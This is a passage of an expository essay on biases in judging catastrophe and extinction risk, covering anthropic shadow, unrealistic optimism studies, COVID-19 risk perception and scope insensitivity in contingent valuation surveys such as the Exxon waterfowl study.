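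Residents who escape a flood have some reason to worry less, because the escape is evidence that the risk is lower than they thought. Suppose a resident thinks a levee is equally likely to be strong, with a 1% chance of failing in each high water, or weak, with a 20% chance. The overall chance of failure is 10.5%. If the levee survives one high water, the chance that it is weak falls from 50% to about 45%, and the chance of failure next time falls to 9.5%. The levee would have to survive seven high waters before the estimate fell below 5%, so a resident who feels safe after one has drawn too strong a conclusion. If the water reached the top of the levee, high waters may be larger than anyone thought, and the resident should perhaps be more worried than before.

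False alarms can affect how much people trust warnings as well as how they judge the hazard. Ahmadi, Karampourian and Samarghandi (2022), in *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, interviewed 10 residents and 17 officials about a flood in Poldokhtar, Iran, in April 2019. Most participants said that earlier false alarms had made people distrust later warnings. Residents also feared thieves and lacked vehicles to move their belongings and livestock, so distrust was only one reason for staying. The interviewers chose the participants deliberately, so the study can't show how common this distrust was.

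An outsider may likewise discount a new warning about extinction because past predictions of doom failed. Those failures are good evidence against new predictions of the same kind made with the same methods, but weaker evidence against a warning about a technology that didn't exist at the time. An outsider who can't tell these cases apart may reasonably give the failures some weight in both.

### Extinction and the survival of observers

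Humanity's long survival is evidence that the extinction risk from natural hazards is low. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a steady 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 3,000, which is less than one in a trillion. At 0.1% per century, it would be about 5%. An outsider who gives a low estimate for asteroids and volcanoes on these grounds is using a far longer record than a flood-plain resident's memory. That record is much weaker evidence of safety from nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century, and almost no evidence of safety from engineered pathogens.

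Even the long record may be misleading, because only survivors can examine it. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars from how often they happened in the past. But if one of these events had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, therefore argue that estimates based on the past systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that are incompatible with the existence of observers.

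Suppose each of 100 similar planets has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and an eruption destroys all potential observers in nine cases out of ten. On average, 50 planets have no eruption, 45 have one and lose their observers, and 5 have one and keep them. Observers exist on 55 planets, and only 5 of these, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would greatly underestimate it.

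In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that we could not have discovered an event that permanently ended life on Earth, but denies that this biases our use of the historical record. The alleged bias resembles survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted, as when an investor studies only the funds that are still trading.

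Comparing two theories about the planets shows how the bias might disappear. The eruption has a 50% chance of happening on the dangerous theory and a 5% chance on the safe one. We exist and have no eruption in our past, which would be true on 50 planets out of 100 if the dangerous theory is right and on 95 if the safe one is. Our evidence therefore favors the safe theory by 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1. Someone who had watched a planet from outside and seen no eruption would get the same ratio, so the loss of observers elsewhere makes no difference.

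If we count only planets with observers, the share with no eruption is 50 out of 55 (91%) under the dangerous theory and 95 out of 95.5 (99.5%) under the safe theory. A quiet past then favors the safe theory by only about 1.1 to 1, so we learn very little from it.

The disagreement here is over whether our own survival counts as evidence. One view is that it doesn't, because we could never have observed our own extinction. But a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have noticed anything if they had killed him. If we should reason like the prisoner, we can take the long human record nearly at face value as evidence that natural extinction risk is low.

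Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the correction doesn't favor specialists over outsiders, because geologists and astronomers estimate the rate of impacts and eruptions from the same record of the past as everyone else. The correction also has little bearing on disasters short of extinction, since a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, for example, would leave plenty of people to record it.

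## Weinstein's students and unrealistic optimism about oneself

Many of the dangers psychologists ask about, such as a heart attack or a car crash, strike one person at a time, whereas a flood threatens a whole town. In the late 1970s the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. Some events were good, such as owning a home or living past 80, and others were bad, such as getting lung cancer or having a heart attack before 40. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

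Some of the students could have been right to rate their risk below average, since a student who doesn't smoke does have a lower risk of lung cancer. But if everyone judged accurately, the group as a whole would rate itself as average. Weinstein called a group's tendency to rate its own chances as better than average "unrealistic optimism". Kruger and Burrus report in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* that his 1998 bibliography of the subject listed more than 300 articles.

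In a doctoral dissertation, *Optimism about future life events*, Lang-Gunn (1984) reports that the students were more optimistic about a bad event if they thought people could control it. For good events, control made no difference, and optimism grew with how desirable and likely the event seemed. Students were also more optimistic about a bad event when they could picture the type of person it happens to, such as smokers for lung cancer. Weinstein concluded that the bias appears when people care about the outcome and think they can control the event.

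In a second experiment, students listed the things that raised or lowered their own chances of eight events, and Weinstein showed the lists to other students. Reading the lists reduced these students' optimism but did not eliminate it. Two years later, Weinstein and Lachendro found that optimism fell just as much when students wrote a list from the viewpoint of a typical student, without learning anything new about others. The students had apparently not considered how careful other people are.

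A person can look optimistic on Weinstein's question by underestimating their own risk or by overestimating other people's. The second experiment suggests that the students were at least partly overestimating other people's risk, because they changed their answers after thinking about their classmates. Someone who makes that mistake would also overestimate the risk to the population as a whole.

### What counts as unrealistic

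Weinstein's question measures comparative optimism. Researchers can also test for absolute optimism, by checking a person's estimate against what happens or against the best available estimate of their risk. Either kind can be tested in one person or in a group, which gives four types. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a critical review of three decades of research, concludes that the main methodological objections apply only to comparative optimism in a group.

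Absolute optimism matters more for forecasts, but it is harder to measure. In a 1977 survey of American college freshmen that Lang-Gunn describes, only 0.7% saw a "very good" chance of leaving college permanently, and 1.3% of leaving temporarily. The estimated dropout rate was between 30% and 50%. This gap doesn't prove that the students were optimistic, because they could all have accurately put their chance of leaving at 30%, and none would have called that chance "very good".

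### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias could produce results like Weinstein's for purely statistical reasons. One reason is that most people's risk of a rare harm can be below average. If nine people each have a 1% risk and the tenth has a 51% risk, the average is 6%, and nine of the ten are right to call their risk below average.

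This would not matter if the tenth person could give an answer high enough to balance the others. But researchers usually offer a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the difficulty with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the United Kingdom develop. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know that their risk is zero, and they circle −1, for a little less likely than average. The group's average answer is

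0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would call this optimism, although everyone answered truthfully. Those who will get cancer would have to circle almost +16 to bring the average to zero. The same thing happens to a smaller degree when people know only a little about their own risk, for example from a family history. In one study the apparent optimism was larger on a scale from −4 to +4 than on a scale from −100 to +100, which is consistent with this argument.

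Small samples add to the problem. A random sample of 100 people has about a 44% chance of including fewer than the expected six who will get lung cancer, and about a 39% chance of including more. A single study is therefore a little more likely to have too few unlucky people than too many. On an unlimited scale, this would even out over many studies, because samples with too many unlucky people are off by larger amounts.

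Harris and Hahn's remaining argument concerns people's estimates of how common an event is. People who are unsure tend to guess too close to the middle of the scale, so they overestimate rare events. Suppose a disease strikes 5% of people, but everyone thinks it strikes 10%. Each person also has a clue about their own risk, such as a test result, that is four times as likely to point to the disease in someone who will get it as in someone who won't. If the clue is right 80% of the time, it points to the disease in 23% of people. Combining the clue with the 10% figure by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, these people put their own chance at about 31%. The other 77% put theirs at about 2.7%. The average estimate of personal risk is then

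0.23 × 30.8% + 0.77 × 2.7% = 9.2%

The group's estimate of its own risk is below the 10% it gives the average person, so the group looks optimistic. But the estimate is nearly twice the true figure of 5%, so the group overestimates the danger. A study that reports only the gap between the two estimates can't distinguish this group from one that underestimates the danger, so it can't show that outsiders' probabilities are too low.

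### Rare events, good and bad

If the objection is right and the apparent optimism comes from rarity, people should also say that they are less likely than average to enjoy rare good events, which would look like pessimism. Wishful thinking gives no reason to expect this.

Kruger and Burrus had already found this pattern when they asked 50 students at the University of Illinois about 28 events. Some events were common and others rare, such as a car accident and a boating accident, or gaining five pounds in ten years and in a week. Students thought they were more likely than average to experience common events and less likely to experience rare ones, whether good or bad. This tendency appeared for 27 of the 28 events. Rarity shifted the average answer by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and desirability by about 0.45.

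Kruger and Burrus explained this by egocentrism. They argued that people think about whether they are likely to own an island and forget that hardly anyone else will. In a second experiment, 101 students compared themselves with the median student instead of the average one. No more than half of a group can be below its median, so lopsided risks couldn't produce the effect, but it appeared again for 35 of 36 events. Harris and Hahn's statistics therefore probably don't explain all of it. Some optimism also remained in the first experiment when students rated their own chances and the average student's separately, which forced them to think about both.

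Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for rarity and the other statistical confounds, and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people overestimated the chances of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people avoided the thought of terrible events. Lang-Gunn's older results differ, since her respondents judged severe events less probable than mild ones, both for themselves and for others. But they also gave high estimates of how common the events were, and lowered their estimates for everyone when she supplied a figure. The effect of severity on people's estimates is therefore unsettled, which matters for judgments about extinction because it is the most severe outcome.

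Repeating Weinstein's surveys doesn't answer the objection, because a statistical artifact should also reappear each time somebody asks the same kind of question. In 2020, Chan and Feldman repeated the study in Weinstein's *Why it won't happen to me* (1984) and again found that people rated their own risk as lower than others', though the effect was weaker, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

### Learning from good news and bad news

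A later line of research doesn't depend on comparison with other people. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, studied how people change their minds. According to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*, 19 people aged 19 to 27 considered 80 unfavorable events, such as various diseases. For each event, they estimated their own chance of experiencing it, saw how often it happens to people in similar circumstances, and then estimated again.

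Suppose that a bad event happens to 30% of people. A participant who had estimated their own risk at 40% gets good news, and one who had estimated it at 20% gets bad news. Both were wrong by 10 points, but Sharot and colleagues found that people revised their estimates further after good news, and 79% of participants showed this asymmetry. Brain scans showed that in participants with more optimistic personalities, activity in part of the right frontal lobe tracked bad news less closely.

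If this held for catastrophes, it would explain low forecasts much better than Weinstein's finding does. An outsider who read one worrying article and one reassuring article of equal quality would end up less worried than before.

The design has a weakness, however. The researchers compare the true frequency with the participant's estimate of their own risk, which may differ from their estimate of other people's risk. Suppose a careful nonsmoker thinks that 20% of people get a certain disease and that her habits cut her odds to a quarter of the usual odds, which puts her own risk at about 6%. She then learns that the true rate is 10%. This is good news, and she should lower her own estimate to about 3%. But the researchers would classify it as bad news because 10% is higher than 6%, and her correct revision would look like a refusal to learn.

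Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, used simulations to show how difficult it is to test properly for optimistic updating. They analyzed five experiments with several imperfect methods and found no evidence of it. They also included good events. If people favor good news, they should revise their estimates more after learning that a good event is more common than they thought. Instead, participants revised their estimates more after learning that it was less common.

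Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, replied that the good and bad news in these experiments differed in size. People generally revise an estimate more when it is further from the figure they are given, and that gap was different for good and bad news, as these averages over Shah and colleagues' experiments show.

| Type of event | Gap between estimate and figure shown, good news | Gap, bad news |
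|---|---|---|
| Bad events | 12.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Good events | 7.3 points | 13.6 points |

The larger gap for bad news about good events could have made people look pessimistic, just as the larger gap for good news about bad events would make them look optimistic. Marks and Baines therefore kept the gap between 3 and 25 points whatever the participant's first estimate. They used 20 good and 20 bad events from the earlier study, and their 51 participants still updated optimistically with the good events included.

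Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, also found optimistic updating for both kinds of event. They asked about events in the next four weeks and chose them so that the true frequencies centered on 50%. This removes a source of bias from the experiment but also makes the events very unlike a catastrophe with a chance of 1% or less.

The two sides then disagreed about events that people neither hope for nor fear. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported uneven updating for these neutral events too, which hope can't explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023) collected new data, found no such effect, and alleged statistical errors in the earlier analysis. Critics and defenders of the bias did most of this testing themselves, and Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* suggested that they design an experiment together.

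Research on depression provides some evidence from outside the two camps. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy people again revised their beliefs about bad events more after good news than after bad news, and depressed people did not, but the results for good events were inconclusive. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more recent study in which people with symptoms of depression were too pessimistic about good events. If that is right, their lack of optimism isn't simply a more accurate view of the world.

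People may also revise their estimates too little, whether the news is good or bad. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people's revisions are generally smaller than Bayes' theorem requires. This would keep outsiders' estimates low if they started low, but it would also keep worried specialists' estimates high.

### Infection with COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare how people judged their own risk and other people's from a new danger that threatened everyone. *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* covers people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between March and May 2020. They thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus, and less likely to pass it on if they did. They showed little or no such optimism about developing severe symptoms.

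In *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, about 1,000 participants were optimistic about infection relative to their peers, putting their own chance at 33 out of 100 on average and their peers' at 42. But they put the chance of dying after infection at 11.3 out of 100 for themselves and 11.4 for their peers. Both estimates were far too pessimistic, since the actual risk across the population was around 1%.

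Some of the optimism about infection may have been accurate. People who stayed at home and wore masks were safer than people who did not, and people who answer surveys about the pandemic may be more careful than average. The difference between infection and death also fits Weinstein's finding about control, since people can avoid crowds but can do little about how ill the virus makes them. However, *Comparative optimism about infection and recovery from COVID‐19*, a survey of 645 British adults recruited through social media, also found optimism about avoiding hospital treatment, and pessimism on some other questions.

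*The cognition, information behaviors, and preventive behaviors of Taiwanese people facing COVID-19* reports that people in Taiwan rated themselves less likely to be infected than their neighbors or colleagues, whom they rated less likely to be infected than other people. They apparently extended some of their optimism to people they knew.

The optimism could also disappear quickly. *Beliefs and Risk Perceptions About COVID-19* reports two representative surveys in France during lockdown. In the earlier survey, people put their own chance of infection 10.6 points below the share of the population they expected to catch the virus. In the later one, they put it 12.3 points above, as their estimate of their own risk had risen and their estimate for the country had fallen. A general habit of thinking oneself safe would not reverse within one lockdown. However, Nautilus' *Why Everyone Thinks They're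 Safer Than Average* (2013) describes research in which comparative optimism persisted after a tornado in Iowa.

None of these surveys shows whether people underestimated the pandemic itself, which requires forecasts of total cases and deaths.

### One's own future and everyone's

People often expect their own lives to improve while being pessimistic about society. In the 1960s Hadley Cantril asked people in many countries to place their lives on a ladder running from the worst possible life to the best. Lang-Gunn reports that people in every country expected to be higher on the ladder in five years. The average expected rating ranged from 5.1 in India to 8.4 in Cuba. Cantril also asked people about their country, and Americans' ratings of their own lives were unrelated to their ratings of the country.

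Watts and Free repeated the questions in national surveys in 1971 and 1972. Americans again expected better lives for themselves, although opinion polls at the time showed a good deal of alienation and pessimism about the country. In a more recent talk, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Tali Sharot said that three in four British people were optimistic about the future of their own families.

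Optimism about one's own life isn't always unrealistic. Students expect to earn more after they graduate, and most of them are right. Pessimism about the country isn't always a mistake either. But because people can be optimistic about themselves and pessimistic about the country, it is hard to infer one outlook from the other. Someone who says "my family will be fine" may also say that the world is getting worse, and a question about human extinction is about the world. Many members of the public also give high probabilities for extinction, which suggests that their optimism about themselves does not carry over.

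Watts and Free thought that Americans could separate their own fate from the nation's "except in the case of war or severe calamity". Extinction is the extreme case. If there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, each person has a 1% chance of dying in that way. Nobody can consistently claim to be safer than average from such an event, so comparative optimism about it would have to be zero.

People can be unrealistically optimistic about their own risk in a disaster that leaves survivors. Suppose an optimist gives a 5% chance to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. The average person's risk of dying in it is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. The optimist might think that good health and a house in the country halve their own risk, to 0.25%, while still giving the pandemic a 5% chance.

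Optimism about oneself could also lower extinction forecasts indirectly. Extinction would kill the forecaster too, so someone certain that their own chance of dying in any catastrophe is at most 0.1% would have to put the chance of extinction in their lifetime at no more than 0.1% to be consistent. But this would happen only if people reasoned from their own safety to humanity's, and the evidence on learning gives some reason to doubt that they do. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, asked participants to revise estimates for the population as well as for themselves. People revised unevenly in both cases, but their prior beliefs could account for the difference in the population estimates, so only the bias about oneself was robust. Garrett and Sharot defend optimistic updating, yet they found little sign of it in the kind of judgment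 that a forecaster makes, although their participants weren't considering events that would kill the whole population, themselves included.

The time horizon weakens the connection further. Someone who was 40 in 2022 would be 118 in 2100, so a forecast of extinction by that date mostly covers years when they expect to be dead. They could accept a high probability without giving up much hope for their own future.

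Psychologists also disagree about how safe people feel from dangers that nobody can control. Weinstein's finding suggests that unrealistic optimism should be weak for extinction, since few people think they can prevent it. In a 1957 psychological essay on disaster, Martha Wolfenstein observed that feelings of personal immunity may be strongest when nothing can be done, because people then have no reason to face the threat. Weinstein's finding deserves more weight because it rests on survey data, while Wolfenstein was offering an interpretation, although his students were not thinking about extinction.

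Even if the bias carried over in full, it would probably be too small to explain much of the gap between specialists and superforecasters. The participants who put their own chance of infection at 33 out of 100 put their peers' at 42, which is about 1.5 times the odds. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' estimate was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, a difference of about 6.3 times in odds. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 1.5 would raise their estimate only from 1% to about 1.5%. The correction would be larger if people had discounted bad news for years, but no study has measured that discounting for extinction or tested superforecasters for the bias.

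Unrealistic optimism could matter more for what people do about a catastrophe than for how likely they think it is. The optimist with the house in the country agrees with everyone else about the chance of the pandemic but has half as much personal reason to pay to prevent it. How much they would pay also depends on how much they care about the other people who would die.

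## Payments to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds

Economists often use contingent valuation surveys to measure how much people care about losses that will never affect them. Respondents read about a plan to protect something that nobody can buy, such as a population of birds, and say what their household would pay for it. Yudkowsky's example of scope neglect comes from such a survey. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers what they would pay to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Some read that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

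### The *Exxon Valdez* and the price of a bird

The survey grew out of a lawsuit. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could prove their losses from the price of fish, but many Americans who would never visit that coast also minded the damage. Later that year a federal appeals court ruled, in a different case, that polluters could owe compensation for this kind of loss if someone could measure it reliably. Surveys were the only known way to measure it. If each of 100 million American households would pay $20 to prevent a spill, the bill would be $2 billion.

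Exxon therefore had a strong interest in whether the surveys worked. It hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute and invited them to propose experiments. One of them had read in a newspaper that more birds died in waste-oil ponds in the middle of the country than in the Alaskan spill. The ponds allowed a simple test of the surveys on a less emotional subject. William Desvousges recalled in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass the test.

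The economists have given slightly different accounts of Exxon's role. Kevin Boyle wrote that the team chose its questions without pressure or guidance from the company. Desvousges wrote that Exxon had circulated a list of research ideas, and he thanked its staff for their guidance on all aspects of the work. Exxon's possible influence is a reason to check the design closely, but the company's interest alone can't explain why three groups of shoppers gave similar answers.

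### What the shoppers read and answered

In May and June 1991, 1,205 adults recruited at two shopping malls near Atlanta completed one of three randomly assigned versions of the bird questionnaire. The researchers chose Atlanta because it lies outside the Central Flyway, the migration route that passes over the ponds, which meant few respondents would ever hunt or watch these birds.

Respondents read that a possible federal rule would make owners cover their ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. They then had to think about their income, expenses and other uses for the money before naming the most their household "would agree to pay each year." The phrase "willing to pay" had confused people in earlier trials.

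The researchers discarded 350 answers, or 29%. Of these, 206 contained no number and 95 were zeros from people who objected to the question, for example because they thought oil companies should pay. The other 49 were too large for the person's income or were statistical outliers. The table gives the results for everyone else. The last two rows come from models that adjusted for characteristics such as age and whether the person hunted waterfowl. In one model, payments do not depend on income, and in the other they rise in proportion to it.

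| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds, as described to respondents | Much less than 1% | Less than 1% | About 2% |
| Answers used | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Average payment | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Median payment | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Average in the model without income | $59 | $59 | $71 |
| Average in the model with income | $81 | $80 | $123 |

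Economists summarize this kind of result with an elasticity, the percentage change in payment for each 1% change in the amount of the good. Between the smallest and largest versions it is

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

An elasticity of 1 would mean that payment rises in proportion to the number of birds. At 0.02, doubling the number raises payment by a little over 1%.

Individual answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the averages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the average payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds runs from about −$21 to +$37, which is consistent with people paying almost 50% more for the larger number. Payments rose by about that much in the model with income, although it fitted the data less well and the difference was only marginally significant. Desvousges and colleagues acknowledged that the smaller rise in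 the other model would also have been significant if their samples had been at least twice as large. We can't conclude that the number of birds had no effect, but even a 50% rise would mean an elasticity below 0.1.

People apparently valued saving the first 2,000 birds at $80 a year, but seemed to place almost no value on saving more. Nobody expects payments to rise in strict proportion, which would mean $8,000 a year for 200,000 birds, and people may value the first birds saved more than later ones. Even so, such a sharp drop is hard to explain.

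The wording may explain part of this. Someone who cares whether the whole population survives could see "less than 1%" and "about 2%" as equally harmless. But that person would have little reason to pay $80 in any of the three versions.

In a companion experiment, the researchers asked 817 other shoppers about oil spills. One program would limit the damage from spills of under 50,000 gallons, and the other would also limit the damage from larger spills. Respondents offered $144 on average for the smaller program and $95 for the larger one, although the median was $50 for both. The question format also affected the answers. When people named their own figure, 3% offered $1,000 or more, but when the researchers proposed $1,000 and asked for a yes or no, 34% agreed. People who already knew what the protection was worth to them should not have answered so differently.

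### Why the number of birds made so little difference

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, proposed that people who read the questionnaire picture a typical image, an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that the strength of their feeling about that bird determines the payment. The number of birds is not part of the picture, so it has little effect unless something draws attention to it. A number like 20,000 is also hard to judge on its own, but someone who saw all three versions side by side would at least notice that one was a hundred times larger than another.

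People show the same neglect of size in other judgments. Patients rate a painful medical procedure by how bad a typical moment was and largely ignore how long it lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end makes them remember the whole procedure as less unpleasant, even though they suffered for longer.

When people do notice size, they seem to add its effect to their feeling about a typical case instead of multiplying the two. Kahneman and Ritov told people that a species in a coastal preserve had declined by some percentage, and varied both the species and the size of the decline. Suppose people would give $10 to help dolphins recover from a small decline and $4 to help a less popular animal. If a larger decline raises the gift for dolphins by $3, it also raises the gift for the other animal by about $3. Someone who valued each animal individually would add more for dolphins, since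 each dolphin is worth more to them.

A broader version of this explanation treats the dollar figure as the expression of an attitude. Kahneman and colleagues represent any response to an issue, whether a payment or a rating, as

response = shared feeling + something specific to the question + random error

and they argue that the shared feeling usually matters most. In one test, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged some of 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said what they would pay for a solution, while others rated the importance of the problem, their support for action, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The payments ranked the issues in nearly the same order as the ratings did, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. This is about as close as the limited reliability of the measures allowed. If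 a payment works like a rating on a scale with no upper limit, there is no reason to expect it to be a hundred times larger for a hundred times as many birds.

How strongly people feel about a problem also depends on what they compare it with. Among visitors who judged a single problem, those who read about damage to coral reefs expected more satisfaction from helping than those who read about a blood cancer among the elderly. But visitors who judged the cancer after the reefs rated the cancer much higher. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people who judged the cancer alone compared it with other diseases, among which it seemed minor, while those who had just judged the reefs compared it with an environmental problem and gave human health priority.

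Another explanation is that people pay for the good feeling of contributing, often called the "warm glow," and saving 2,000 birds may feel as good as saving 200,000. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested in 1992 that survey answers measure this moral satisfaction. An economist could reply that someone who would actually pay $80 for a warm glow still values the program at $80. But people may not pay what they say they will. In an experiment on protecting rivers in Montana, more people promised money than gave it when asked for cash. However, the gifts were similar in size to the promises, which is hard to explain if the promises only expressed feelings.

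### The dispute over scope tests

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules on compensation for oil spills, asked six experts whether the surveys were reliable enough to use. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, led the panel. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) called the bird result "very striking." The panel accepted that payment per bird should fall as the number of birds rises, but found it hard to see how it could fall to zero in a consistent set of choices. It also noted the objection about the percentages.

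The panel decided that a survey would be unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" (quoted in Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016, *On the adequacy of scope test results*). Researchers who wanted to use a survey in court then had to run a scope test, in which separate groups value different amounts of the same good.

Carson (1997) defended these surveys in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He agreed that a survey could produce answers insensitive to scope but blamed poor design. Respondents may not understand what they are being asked to pay for, or may doubt that the government will deliver it. They may also reasonably think that two programs amount to the same thing. If a habitat shelters five endangered species, a respondent who reads that buying it will protect two of them may assume that it will protect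 all five.

Carson also disputed the original evidence. In the 1980s Kahneman had reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to preserve fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area of the province. Carson measured the graph Kahneman had published and found that the payment for all the lakes was about 50% higher. The figures came from a short telephone survey, and nobody had published a statistical test of the difference. Critics had said that few tests with separate groups existed apart from their own and Exxon's, but Carson listed more than 30 and argued that insensitivity to scope was not the typical result.

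Kahneman and colleagues replied that some sensitivity to scope is not enough. They cited a study in which residents of four western states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. They also objected to an experiment by Carson and others in which people paid more to restore four species than two. The smaller program covered two little-known fish, and the larger one added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, so people may have paid more simply because of the eagle.

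The critics wanted a stricter test, in which payments for the parts of a program have to add up:

payment for A and B together = payment for A + payment for B by someone who already has A

One study failed a related test badly. People would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when asked about it alone. Other respondents, who said what they would pay for environmental protection in general and then divided the money among programs, gave the same protection $0.29. Carson argued that economic theory predicts large differences of this kind, because someone who has already paid for several programs has less money and less need for another. He also pointed out that a scope test shows only whether people will pay more for a larger benefit, and that working out how much more they should pay takes strong extra assumptions about what they want.

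Kahneman and colleagues thought the sums in these surveys were too small for limited income to explain the results. They added that if cleaning a few lakes satisfied the public's wish for clean lakes, polluters would benefit. The two sides were still arguing in 2016 about how much sensitivity to scope is adequate. Carson is right that no formula gives the correct increase in payment for more ducks or lakes, since a person might care mainly that some birds survive.

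### Paying for smaller risks of death

It is easier to say how payments should change when the good is a person's own safety. Let U be how much better someone thinks it is to live through the year than to die, and m the value to them of one more dollar. Cutting their chance of death by Δ is worth Δ × U. Paying x dollars costs them about x × m, as long as x is small compared with their income. The most they should pay is the amount at which the two are equal:

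x = (U / m) × Δ

Since U and m hardly change, x should rise almost in proportion to Δ. Someone who would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk should pay nearly $100 to remove a 2 in 100,000 risk. This holds however much the person values life, so differences in taste can't justify a large departure from proportionality.

The chlorinated water study Yudkowsky cites falls far short of this standard. The payments imply that respondents valued each death prevented at about $945,000 when the risk was low and about $6,300, or 150 times less, when it was high.

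The next table compares several studies that Kahneman and colleagues cite. The formula for elasticity is the same as for the birds.

| What people paid for | Increase in the amount | Increase in payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 28% | 0.06 |
| Removing a risk from drinking water | About 600 times | About 300% | 0.22 |
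| Preventing nonfatal road injuries | 3 times | 29% | 0.23 |
| Saving lives, in a laboratory study | 10 times | None | 0 |

The elasticity is higher for water and roads than for birds and wilderness, but still less than a quarter of what it would be if payments were proportional to scope. The road injury study is especially informative because the safety program was only three times larger, so few people could have run out of money. The laboratory study concerned other people's lives, for which the formula is a weaker guide. Total concern for human victims may even fall as their number grows.

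Disbelief could explain some of these results. The higher risk in the water study, 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people each year, adds up to about a 16% chance of death from tap water over 70 years, and a respondent who had drunk it all their life might reasonably doubt this. If they thought the risk was a tenth of the stated figure, their payment should be a tenth as large. Arrow and colleagues similarly noted that people answering environmental surveys may assume accidents are seldom as bad as the experts claim. Researchers who record only the payment can't tell whether a respondent ignored the size of the risk or didn't believe it.

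### What scope insensitivity does to a forecast

Apart from this possible disbelief, these studies concern how much people value preventing a loss, not how likely they think it is. Someone could accurately forecast a pandemic and still pay about the same to prevent one that would kill 8 million people as one that would kill 800 million.

Scope insensitivity also doesn't prove that people undervalue large losses. If $80 is right for 2,000 birds, then $88 is probably too little for 200,000, but if $88 is right for 200,000, then 2,000 birds may be worth as little as 88 cents. To argue that the public spends too little on preventing catastrophes, one has to show that its spending on smaller dangers is about right, or give some other reason for valuing the larger loss more. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, which is an obvious reason, but the bird results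 add no support for it.

Kahneman and colleagues think that the same reliance on typical cases also leads people to ignore how common something is when they judge probabilities. Given a description of a flashy, argumentative man, people judge whether he is a lawyer by how well he fits their image of one, and give too little weight to how many lawyers there are. A vivid story about an engineered virus that matches people's idea of how the world might end could therefore seem more likely than it is, which would raise their estimates of the probability of extinction.

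Another finding points the other way. When people estimate how many Stanford students major in either English or geography, their answer is barely higher than their estimate for the more popular subject alone. Suppose someone gives nuclear war a 1% chance of ending humanity this century, engineered pandemics 1%, and all other causes 2%. The total should be close to 4%, but someone who judged risks the same way would say only a little over 2%. This error would roughly halve the estimate, a larger effect on a forecast than anything in the bird study. However, the participants in the Stanford study were not judging disasters, and specialists who add up lists of causes could make the same mistake.

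## Refugees, a named child and concern about mass death

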